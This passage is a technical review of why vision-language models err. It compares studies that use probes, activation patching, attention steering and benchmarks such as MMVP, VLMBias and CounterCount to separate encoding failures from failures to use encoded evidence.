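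The definition of φ also leaves open what counts as "enough signal". A sufficiently powerful decoder might recover almost everything in a picture from the visual tokens, and nearly every error would then count as a utilisation failure. A simple probe sets a stricter standard, but the choice of probe still affects the result. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that, in Chameleon-7B, a probe with access to the full hidden state performed at its ceiling at every layer, so it could not show which layers mattered. A probe limited to one direction gave a better indication, but it was informative over 16 layers and could not identify the one where changing that direction had the largest effect.

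### Correcting errors by increasing attention

If the evidence is present and the model does not use it, directing more attention to it should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the attention scores between every word of the question and the visual tokens inside the object's box, at every layer. After the softmax, this gives each of those tokens about 7.4 times as much weight relative to everything else. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence, compared with 12% where it had not. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. Adding 3 instead corrected more errors but made 10% of the correct answers wrong.

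The difference between 25.2% and 12% is good evidence that the probe detects something relevant to the answer. It does not prove that the probe sorted the errors correctly, because objects with detected evidence are probably larger or clearer, and extra attention might help more with such objects anyway. Comparing errors on objects of similar size and sharpness would be a better test.

A person has to supply the box, so the method cannot correct errors in ordinary use. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) instead used the model's own attention in deep layers to choose which regions to highlight. This raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training, which suggests that these models often attend to useful regions even when they answer wrongly.

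About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained wrong after the intervention. In some of them the probe may have been mistaken, and in others the extra attention may have been too weak. The fault may also lie later, as it did with the squiggles, or a strong expectation may have outweighed the evidence after it reached the answer. An estimated 70% to 84% of errors had evidence, depending on the model, and multiplying that share by the 25.2% gives 18% to 21% of all errors that extra attention to the object corrected. For the rest of the errors with detected evidence, the claim that the model encoded the evidence depends on the probe.

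## Errors that begin in perception

Veikherman and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their study to unused evidence, but they asked only about the colour, material or shape of objects that people had outlined and labelled. Other questions depend on a detail a few pixels wide, or on a shape that has no name. A model may not encode such evidence, or may encode it in a form that its language model can't use.

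Shrinking an image is the simplest way to lose detail. The vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes images 336 pixels wide. When a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to that size, each new pixel combines about 12 × 12 original ones. A distant traffic lamp ten pixels across then covers less than one pixel, so its colour blends with its surroundings, and no later layer can reliably separate the two.

*The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this trade-off between a wide view and fine detail limits current VLMs. Its method has the model propose crops of the image to inspect before it answers. This improved results on high-resolution benchmarks, especially for searches through remote-sensing images. A crop can restore pixels that the first encoding discarded, but it also removes distractions, so the improvement doesn't prove that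 the detail was missing from the first encoding. Enlarging the same region of the shrunken image would be a useful control, because it removes the distractions without adding detail.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

Much of the early evidence against vision encoders concerned CLIP, which most open VLMs then used. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced *CLIP-blind pairs*, pairs of images that look clearly different but have nearly identical CLIP vectors. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The paper's MMVP benchmark consists of 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both images, so guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and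 Gemini scored below 25% on the pairs.

The researchers also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This suggests that the errors begin in the encoder, but nine patterns are a small sample, and a pattern could be hard for CLIP and for a language model for different reasons. Better evidence came from changing the encoder. Mixing DINOv2 features into LLaVA improved its MMVP score, although the model became much worse at following instructions when DINOv2 features made up more than about three quarters of the mix.

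However, CLIP compares images using one summary vector per image, while LLaVA receives a vector for every patch. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with VLMs that use the same encoder and weights. On a version of MMVP, CLIP got 14.0% of pairs right, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 36.0%, and a VLM built on Llama 3 got 50.0%. On pairs that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another, CLIP got 1.9% and LLaVA got 93.2%. CLIP can score below chance because it tends to choose the same caption for both images in a pair, which makes one of the two answers wrong.

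The researchers trained one version of LLaVA on the summary vector alone and another, in the same way, on all the patches. The first had a left/right score of 8.7%, and the second 68.9%. The patches therefore contained spatial information that the summary lacked. A CLIP-blind pair shows that the summary vector poorly captures the difference between two images, but the encoder may still have kept that difference in the patches. Some of the MMVP pairs that LLaVA still got wrong may involve encoding failures, but these scores cannot show how many.

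### Lines, circles and other simple shapes

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial models on seven tasks that a young child could do, such as counting how often two lines cross or identifying the circled letter in a word. The models averaged 58.1%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.8%. Most models did better when the researchers put more space between the shapes or letters, as one would expect if their vision were blurred.

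But the study also contains evidence against this explanation. On line crossings, linear probes trained on the vision encoders of two small open VLMs were at least 99.47% accurate, while the VLMs themselves got 33% and 38%, about the same as guessing. On whether two circles overlap or touch, the probes were again nearly perfect, while the VLMs got 73% and 84%.

The probes learned from thousands of labelled images of exactly these kinds. A probe trained only on circles that were farther apart did poorly on close ones, so the information was present, but a probe needed training on hard cases to read it. The researchers probed only two of the seven tasks, leaving out the harder ones, such as tracing paths or counting overlapping shapes.

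Newer models still struggle with such tasks. On *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of visual skills that children develop before they can speak, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while people scored 94.1%. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 items in 17 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. None of the six models solved any of the five items about the sequence of line intersections. These scores do not show which component causes the failures.

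### Testing the components separately

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared a VLM's written answers with linear probes on the outputs of its encoder, connector and language model. Each probe used the average of all the vectors in that output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer | Chance |
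|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 6.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 6.6 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 25 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 25 |

For dog breeds, nearly all of the loss occurs after the connector. The probe learned from labelled examples of each breed, whereas the VLM had to rely on associations it had already learned between names and appearances. Chandhok and colleagues suggest the loss occurs because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy rose from 31.0% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 49.4% with a 34-billion-parameter one, while the encoder probe stayed at about 91%. The encoder's output therefore contains the information needed to distinguish the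 breeds, but the language model has not learned to use this information.

Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for errors about spatial arrangement because a probe of its output scored only about 50%. But the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, while the text-only language model got 25.6%, roughly chance. The difference must have come from the image, so the encoder must have passed on more information than the probe detected. The probe probably missed it because of the averaging, which discards much of the information about where things are. CLIP's summary vector has the same problem. This leaves little support for the study's main evidence of an encoder failure.

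The connector seems to preserve most of what these probes can detect. However, *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that 40–60% of an image's nearest neighbours changed after the connector, and that models tended to perform poorly where the loss was high. The two findings are compatible, because a connector can change which images are close together while keeping a particular fact decodable. Zhang cautions that differences in decodability between layers don't measure how much information was lost.

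Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested whether a language model can repair a weak encoding. They took 567 photographs of animals and people with 2,840 labelled parts, such as a cat's ear, and applied the logit lens to the patches covering each part. A part's score depends on how highly its name ranks in the vocabulary:

score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

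A score of 0.8 means that the name ranks about eighth in a vocabulary of 32,000. The LLaVA models studied averaged at least 0.8.

The researchers then blocked attention between the patches covering a part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, which suggests that the encoder had already given those patches most of the context they needed. Blocking it in both components lowered the scores sharply, but when it was blocked only in the encoder, the language model recovered much of the loss. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it recovered almost all of the loss from blocking attention in the last six of the encoder's 24 layers.

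Blocking the last 12 or 18 layers caused a loss that the language model could not fully repair. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers do something irreplaceable. But blocking those too made almost no further difference, which suggests that the middle twelve matter more. The study measured part names in the visual tokens, not the model's answers. It shows that language models can rebuild context from surrounding patches, but each animal or person filled at least a fifth of the picture, and the study did not test details too small for any patch to preserve.

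### Shapes without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, attribute many visual failures to training that teaches models to turn images into words. They argue that a VLM compares two things by naming them and matching the names, which works for a bicycle pedal but not for an unnamed joint in the frame. To test this, they marked a point or shape in one image and asked models to find its match among four candidates in another. As in Fu and colleagues' study, a readout picked the candidate whose vectors were most similar. These are the percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B:

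| What the model must match | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Random squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

When names were unavailable, scores fell far more for written answers than for the readout. For object parts, the better of the written scores fell by 17.4 points and the readout by 7.0. The readout's smaller drop suggests that unnamed parts are also harder to distinguish in the model's representations. Reasoning in words made the squiggle results worse, which Shahgir and colleagues attribute to invented descriptions that misled the model.

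They then taught the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B an arbitrary name for each squiggle, using tasks that did not involve comparing images. Its matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with ordinary words such as "cup" and to 62.8% with random strings. Training directly on 1,000 matching examples raised accuracy to 98.7% on new squiggles of similar complexity, and from 28.6% to 90.5% on medium-sized mazes, a shape absent from the training examples. Names therefore help but are not necessary, and the architecture can support direct visual comparison. The claim that pretraining caused the shortcut is less certain, because the researchers changed only the later training.

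### What "perception" means in newer studies

Several 2026 papers call perception the main bottleneck, but they often include both encoding an image and extracting information from the encoding. *MIRL* (2026) makes a theoretical argument about models that describe an image before reasoning about it. If I is the image, q the question, D the description and a the answer, then

I(a; I | q) ≤ I(D; I | q)

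where I(x; y | q) is the information that x and y share, given the question. In other words, the answer can't contain more information about the image than the description does. This holds only if the answer depends on the image solely through the description. A VLM can still attend to its visual tokens while it reasons, so for VLMs the inequality is an analogy, as the paper acknowledges.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, gave four VLMs a stronger model's descriptions of images and counted how many of their errors this fixed. They also gave each VLM's own descriptions to the stronger model, to see how many errors better reasoning would fix. An error fixed both ways counts in both totals. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with images, better descriptions fixed more errors than better reasoning did for all four VLMs. On MME, a general benchmark,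 better reasoning fixed more errors for two Qwen models, better descriptions fixed many more for Gemma-3-27B, and the two were comparable for Llama 4 Scout.

The method is somewhat biased towards classifying errors as perceptual. The VLM had two chances to correct an error using each stronger model's description, once with the image and once without, while each stronger model had only one chance to correct it by reasoning. More importantly, a written description helps both when the VLM failed to encode the evidence and when it encoded the evidence but didn't use it, so the perception share includes both representation and utilisation failures.

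A similar ambiguity affects *CueClash* (2026), which asks about the positions of objects in three dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86% from the image alone and 96% when it also received the objects' coordinates, and GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 94%. Step-by-step reasoning without coordinates didn't help either model. Their main difficulty was obtaining the positions from the image, but coordinates bypass both encoding and extraction, so the scores don't show which of the two failed. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 70% from the image and 68% with coordinates, so it also had trouble reasoning about positions it was given.

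*See, Think, Use* (2026) asked models to draw boxes around objects, then checked whether their answers agreed with the boxes. Across two model families and six datasets, they did, except on images that contradicted a common expectation. This suggests that many wrong answers are accurate reports of what the model misperceived. But the boxes are also outputs, so a model that encodes an object correctly but fails to extract its location would draw the wrong box, and the test would count this as an error in perception.

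### Why the average is misleading

Missing evidence best explains errors about details smaller than the encoder can resolve and about badly degraded images. For dog breeds, squiggles and closely spaced circles, the encoder often preserves the relevant difference, but the language model needs training to use it. The evidence that encoded information goes unused is strongest for the attributes of clearly visible objects and for tasks such as matching points in two photographs of one scene. Takishita and colleagues found that a larger language model could repair more of a weakened encoding, so the same encoder could limit one VLM but not another.

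The proportions also depend on the pictures. When Veikherman and colleagues added increasing noise to the objects in their LLaVA test, keeping the questions and model the same, the share of the original errors with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, while the model's overall error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. An overall rate can therefore hide differences between kinds of picture. Suppose a test produces 80 errors about large objects, 90% of them utilisation failures, and 20 about tiny objects, 10% of them utilisation failures. The overall rate is 74%. A developer working with satellite images, where tiny objects matter most, could wrongly conclude that a better encoder would do little, when it would address most of the errors about those objects.

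### When a false answer matches what the model encoded

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) gives two examples of wrong answers that look alike but have different origins. Shown Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, a model placed it in Beijing. A follow-up question revealed that the model had mistaken the building for the Forbidden City, so its answer followed correctly from a wrong identification. Shown a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, a model recognised the species but said that it came from the East Coast of North America.

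If glare causes the encoder to represent a red traffic light as green, the answer "green" is false but matches what the model encoded. Two other errors would give the user the same answer. In accurate perception with a confabulated interpretation, the model encodes red, and in gap-filling, it encodes no colour.

A perceptual error can also lead to confabulation. A model that encodes a red traffic light as green may add that the cars are moving, although it has encoded them as stationary. The answer then contains both a misperception (the colour) and a confabulation (the moving cars), so a single label would be wrong. Comparing the evidence for "red" and "green" in the visual tokens would help to distinguish a misperception of the colour from a later failure or an invented detail.

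## How encoded evidence loses to expectation before the answer

The three-legged ostrich comes from VLMBias, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues built from familiar things with one feature changed. Its images also include shoes with a four-striped Adidas logo, flags with an extra star, chessboards with a missing piece and Sudoku grids with an extra row. The wording of the questions doesn't suggest the usual answer. On these images, five VLMs were right 17.05% of the time on average, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual answer. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

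### Familiar things with one part changed

Lost detail is unlikely to be the main cause. Vo and colleagues showed each picture at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels, and size made little difference. A linear probe on vision encoders also identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, though a probe might learn to detect traces of the editing instead.

The expectation can also come from the picture. One VLMBias task shows a grid of cells containing circles or tally marks, in which the number of marks follows a pattern except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers were the number the pattern implied.

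Newer models do better but still fail often. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and edited images. They kept most of the numbers small to make counting easy and switched off the models' reasoning. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on edited ones, while people who saw each image for a few seconds scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on edited ones.

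The familiar number accounted for 77% of the errors on edited images, compared with the third expected if the models had picked at random among each question's three wrong options. The models gave the familiar number in 64–67% of answers when the edit had removed a part and in 22–36% when it had added one. A model can find an extra tail in the picture, but it has nothing to find when a leg is missing.

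### The ostrich pair, layer by layer

Zhou and colleagues followed 197 VLMBias image pairs, all with answers between 1 and 9, through Qwen-3B. The model answered 138 of the ordinary images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the edited image the same answer as the ordinary one.

The researchers trained one probe per layer, at the last position of the prompt, on ordinary photographs whose objects the model had counted correctly, so the probes could not learn traces of editing. When the model gave the expected count for an edited image, the probe had assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for Qwen-3B and 62.5% for Qwen-7B, before the expected count permanently overtook it. These figures include only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out photographs.

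This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can have the right count available near its answer and still give the expected one. But a count could pass 50% at any of several layers, and the probabilities in individual examples rose and fell a lot between layers, so an irrelevant count might sometimes pass too. Measuring how often "five" does so for a three-legged ostrich would give a useful baseline. In the remaining cases, the true count never became clearly readable at this position, and the probes can't show whether the model failed to encode it or left it in the visual tokens.

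Zhou and colleagues next asked when a change inside the model starts to predict a change in its output. For the ostriches, they subtracted the score for "two" from the score for "three", once using the probe's scores and once using the model's logits. Suppose the probe's difference is −4 for the ordinary ostrich and +1 for the edited one, while the model's is −6 and −5.5. The internal change is then 5, and the output change is only 0.5. If the internal change contributes to the answer, pairs with larger internal changes should have larger output changes.

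In layers 12 to 23, the output change was 0.123 logits larger for each standard deviation increase in the internal change. In layers 24 to 35, it was 0.876 logits larger. Some of this rise would occur in any model, because the final layer's state at the last position completely determines the output, so a good probe there must track the output closely. The probes' accuracy also rose sharply only after layer 16, so the average for layers 12 to 23 includes some layers where they read the count poorly. Qwen-7B and LLaVA showed the same late rise, though it started at different depths.

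To test cause and effect, the researchers used activation replacement in Qwen-3B. They copied the state at the last prompt position from the edited image's run into the ordinary image's run, one layer at a time:

| Where they replaced the state | Average shift toward the true count (logits) |
|---|---|
| Input to layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 |
| Output of layer 27 | 0.223 |
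| Output of the last layer (35) | 0.301 |

The model computes its answer from the state in the last row alone, so replacing that state must reproduce the output for the edited image. The value there, 0.301, is therefore the average effect of the edit itself, which is small. If "two" led "three" by 3 logits on the ordinary ostrich, an effect of this size would lower the odds of "two" over "three" only from about 20 to 1 to about 15 to 1.

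Much of the effect arises at the attention step of layer 27. Replacing the state just before that layer produced 22% of the full effect, and replacing it just after the attention step produced 75%. The layer's MLP step added nothing, and neither neighbouring layer showed a similar jump. Zhou and colleagues did this experiment only in Qwen-3B, so the exact layer may be specific to that model.

The jump also shows that most of the information that influenced the answer came from earlier positions, through attention in layer 27. Those positions could be visual tokens, or question tokens that had already drawn on the visual tokens. In the altered run, every position except the last still held information from the ordinary ostrich, and the last position could still attend to it. A count in the replaced state before layer 27 therefore had little influence on the answer, even though a probe could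 often read one there.

This shift was toward the true count, so the experiment shows where visual evidence affects the answer but not where the expectation comes to outweigh that evidence. To find the second, a researcher could remove the contributions of single layers from the run on the edited ostrich image and see which removal makes the model answer "three".

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) also finds visual information in models whose answers follow the expectation. Replacing the states at every position turned 60–84% of its models' visually correct answers into the expected ones. This is a less precise test of location, because replacing every position comes close to replacing the image. The visual answer beat the expected one more often in the larger of two InternVL2 models, on 87% of colour questions with 26 billion parameters compared with 58% with 8 billion.

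### Attention to the right region

*Seeing but Not Believing*, by Liu et al., measured models' attention using images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the early layers, the models attended mainly to the question. In deeper layers, the marked region received much more attention per token than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in four VLMs that read text from images. The passages containing the answer received no extra attention in roughly the first half of the layers, then clearly more from the middle layers to the last.

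The highlighting method from Liu et al. has five steps:

1. On about 100 marked examples, measure how well the attention in each layer separates the marked patches from the others, and keep the best tenth of the layers.
2. For a new image and question, average the attention that these layers give to each patch.
3. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as every neighbour, replace its score with the neighbours' average, because real evidence usually covers several adjacent patches. Then smooth the map.
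4. Darken the image where the map is low. The researchers multiply each pixel by 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is the map's value at that point. A pixel with *e* = 1 stays as it was, and one with *e* = 0 keeps half its brightness.
5. Ask the question again with the darkened image.

Across eight models and four question sets, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. A text instruction to look at the visual evidence changed the models' scores by less than one point.

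However, we can infer little about LLaVA's own attention from the size of its gain, because a memory problem led the researchers to use Qwen2.5-VL to produce the darkened images for the LLaVA and InternVL models. The Qwen and Gemma models still improved clearly, by 4.6 to 6.5 points. All four sets of questions mostly involve reading text in documents, receipts, infographics or photographs, so the method might help less with questions about legs or colours. Darkening also changes the vision encoder's input, so some of the improvement may come from a better encoding of the relevant region, with less clutter around it, rather than from better use of the original encoding.

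Attention to a region does not show that the model used its content, because the vectors there may lack the needed detail, or later steps may not use what attention retrieves. *What's in the Image?* tested this in InternVL2-76B, which has about 80 layers. Blocking attention to the visual tokens from layer 40 onward hardly changed which objects the model mentioned in its descriptions. An attention map from layer 60 could therefore highlight the right object even if that attention contributed little to the answer. However, the test used general descriptions, and questions about small details might depend more on late layers.

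Alzahrani and colleagues found that attention does vary with accuracy. On their edited images, the counted parts received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and 19.6% more for Gemma-3-4B. This is compatible with Liu et al.'s result, because the right region can receive more attention than its surroundings but still less than it does when the model answers correctly. But when Alzahrani and colleagues increased attention to the counted parts in 14 models, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Weak attention therefore seems to explain a small part of these errors.

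### Counts that do not reach the answer

Models also fail to report counts they have encoded when they have no reason to expect a particular number. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tested four small models from the InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL families on pictures they made of one to nine separate objects on a white background. They trained one set of probes to predict the true count from the model's state at the end of the prompt, and another to predict the model's answer from the same state. Most types of probe did well at both tasks. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the answer, which suggests that the models often encode the count before the answer.

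The two kinds of probe also seemed to use different directions in the hidden state. In a toy example, the state is (3, 2). A probe that reads the first coordinate finds the true count, three, and a probe that reads the second finds the model's answer, two. If the output head depends only on the second coordinate, the model answers "two" even though the state also contains the true count. El-Shangiti and colleagues measured the overlap between the directions on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same). The average overlap was close to 0 for the two nonlinear types of probe and higher for the linear types.

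These low scores are weaker evidence of misalignment than they seem. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, many of which may carry the same information, so two probes can learn the same task from different coordinates. The average also includes Qwen3-VL-8B, which was right on 67–92% of the images, depending on the set, so its true-count and answer probes learned from mostly identical labels. If the directions hardly overlap even then, some of the difference probably comes from how the probes learned rather than a conflict in the model. Comparing two probes trained on the same labels from different random starts would show how much.

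*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the directions that encode a count in text-only models with the models' own output heads. These directions were nearly at right angles to the output head's rows for the digits, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.032. Changing only the nine digit rows raised accuracy to between 60.7% and 100% when the model could answer only with a digit. The change failed when the model wrote freely, but a correction earlier in the network worked in both settings. Encoded counts can therefore fail to reach the answer even in text-only models.

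El-Shangiti and colleagues also steered one model, InternVL2-1B, by adding the direction for the true count and subtracting the direction for the count it had given. On the set where this worked best, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions had no effect or lowered accuracy. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, and a push toward "five" might produce "five" whatever the image contains. Steering toward randomly chosen wrong counts would show how much of the effect comes from a general ability to push the model toward any count.

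Their practical method does not need the right answer. A detector trained on hidden states estimates whether the model's count is wrong. If it predicts an error, the researchers show the model its earlier answer and add, "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". This raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points and a maximum of 15.6. Asking the model again every time, without a detector, did better in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and equally well in one. The detector was most useful for InternVL2-1B, whose accuracy on some datasets fell when the researchers challenged every answer. The correction also rules out one wrong answer, so a model that just moves to a neighbouring number will sometimes be right. The gain is therefore only modest evidence that the model recovered a count it had already encoded.

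In some current commercial models, the mismatch is visible without probes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked models to both count and list the objects in crowded synthetic scenes, then compared the stated count with the number of items listed. When the count came first, replacing it with the number of items listed reduced the error by about 76% for GPT-6.1 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at their lowest reasoning setting. The same replacement made Gemini 3.8 much less accurate because its lists degenerated. The first two models got more information from the image when they listed objects one at a time than when they were asked directly for the total.

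### Facts about things shown and things named

A model can also recognise something in an image but fail to recall what it knows about it. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families about landmarks, foods, animals and other subjects in two ways. In one version, the question named the subject, such as Stonehenge, and the image was random pixels. In the other, the image showed Stonehenge and the question referred only to "the image".

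The researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the subject from its picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer from a meaningless image without the name. On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.70% of the time when the question named the subject and 42.05% when the image showed it. The largest gap was for handwritten digits. The models answered sums such as 5 + 17 correctly 98.66% of the time when both numbers were typed, but 31.28% when the 5 was a picture.

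The way the questions were selected somewhat inflates the gap. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the name and could not guess without it. Some lucky answers therefore counted toward the named version but not the shown one. This effect could hardly account for a gap of more than 40 points, but "half" probably overstates how much recall these models lost.

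In LLaVA, successful answers also gained most of their probability earlier, in layers 15 to 25, while failures often did so later. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) explains why timing could matter. When a text model processes the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", MLPs in its early layers add facts linked to the name, such as the glacier's location in Argentina. In the LLaVA models the paper examined, visual tokens came to represent a recognisable thing only in the middle layers or later. By then, they had already passed the MLPs that would have added the facts.

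Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 VLMs with the same or corresponding language models on questions about subjects the VLMs had identified correctly. Eleven did worse when they had to rely on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19% with images and 30% with text, and GPT-4o scored 73% and 77%. Both Gemma 3 models did equally well with images and text, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL model did slightly better with images. Probes could identify what the image showed from the earliest layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the explanation predicts. More extensive training on images seems to reduce or remove the problem, so the results from Ashok and colleagues may not apply to current models.

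To test the explanation, the researchers took questions that three LLaVA models got wrong and their text models got right. Copying the outputs of the text model's early MLPs into the VLM corrected 35% of the answers, while copying them to random positions corrected 16%. However, the copied outputs may already have contained "Argentina", in which case the experiment gave the VLM the fact itself instead of just restoring its ability to retrieve it.

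### Failed search or failed filtering

The recall studies fit a failure of search, like that of patients who cannot recall a list but recognise its items. The model knows the fact and recognises the subject, and it recalls the fact when given a better cue, the subject's name. Step-by-step answers also let a model name the subject before it looks for the fact. They raised accuracy with images from 56% to 71% in Pixtral-Large and from 28% to 43% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve. These failures can occur without a familiar wrong answer interfering, as can those with objects on white backgrounds, where nothing suggests a particular number.

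Highlighting also works as a cue, since pointing to the evidence helped and a general instruction to look did not. The search account would have stronger support if highlighting helped more where probes could already recover the answer, as extra attention did in the errors VELens sorted.

The VLMBias results fit filtering better. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name in the edited picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, accuracy fell by two to six points. The name strengthened the expectation without making the stripes any harder to see. Alzahrani and colleagues weakened the expectation by blurring everything except the counted parts, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points and made the familiar answer 4.8 points less common. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, presumably because the models recognised the parrot anyway.

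Removing the background from VLMBias images had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. It also removed distractions, so it could have helped search as well as filtering. The share of expected answers fell by 40.58 points, almost twice as much as accuracy rose. Weakening the expectation is thus not enough if the model can't extract the right count, and about half of the expected answers that disappeared were replaced by other wrong ones.

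Results for Qwen3-VL-8B give a rough idea of how much expectation lowers accuracy. In the study by El-Shangiti and colleagues, this model counted between 67% and 92% of the plain sets of objects correctly. On the edited counting images in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, it was right 14.8% of the time and gave the expected answer 83.2% of the time. GPT-5's figures were almost the same, at 15.1% and 84.5%. The comparison is imperfect because separate objects on white are easier to count than the parts of an animal or a logo. But a general weakness in counting would not make a model give the expected number so consistently.

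Warnings and reasoning do little to overcome a strong expectation. When Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Reasoning before answering added an average of 3.8 points in the four models they tested, far less than step-by-step answers added to fact recall in Pixtral-Large. In VLMBias, asking the models to double-check barely helped, and showing them examples of five-legged pumas did not help.

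The two failures can also combine. In Qwen-3B, most of the influential information about the edited image reached the answer position only at layer 27 of 36. If the model already strongly favored the expected count by then, a slow search would produce the same wrong answer as a weak filter. To distinguish the two, researchers could draw a box around the ostrich's legs and repeat the layer-by-layer probes. The box should make "three" readable earlier only if the slow search caused the error.

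## Correct facts combined into a wrong conclusion

Unlike the ostrich question, many questions about images depend on several facts, and a model can read every fact correctly but still combine them into a wrong answer. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) tested this in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* with grids of cards. Each card gives an item's cost, weight, value, colour and type, and lists the items it is compatible with. The model must choose a set of items that stays within a cost limit and a weight limit, includes a required colour, doesn't have too many items of one type and contains no incompatible pair.

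Suppose four cards each show an item and its price. A costs 13, B costs 3, C costs 8 and D costs 12. The model must choose three items that cost no more than 26 in total, and it can't choose both C and D. The only valid set is A, B and C, which costs 24. A model might give all four prices correctly when asked about one card at a time, but then choose A, B and D, which costs 28.

An error like this could mean that the model has accurate facts but misinterprets them. It could also mean that the model is bad at this kind of puzzle, with or without a picture.

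### Reading the cards and choosing a set

Dai and colleagues generated 1,600 grids, 400 each with two, four, six and eight cards. Each grid had exactly one valid set, which contained both cards in the two-card grids and three cards in the others. They tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When given one card at a time, seven models read every detail of all 8,000 cards correctly, and the eighth got one card wrong.

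Choosing a valid set was much harder. Gemma-3-27B, one of the seven models that read the cards perfectly, had the highest score on eight-card grids, giving a valid set for 19.75% of them. Eight cards can form 56 groups of three, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. Scores fell as grids got larger partly because there were more wrong groups to choose from. With four cards, Gemma-3-27B scored 70.5% and guessing would score 25%, so the model did about 2.8 times as well as guessing with four cards and 11 times as well with eight.

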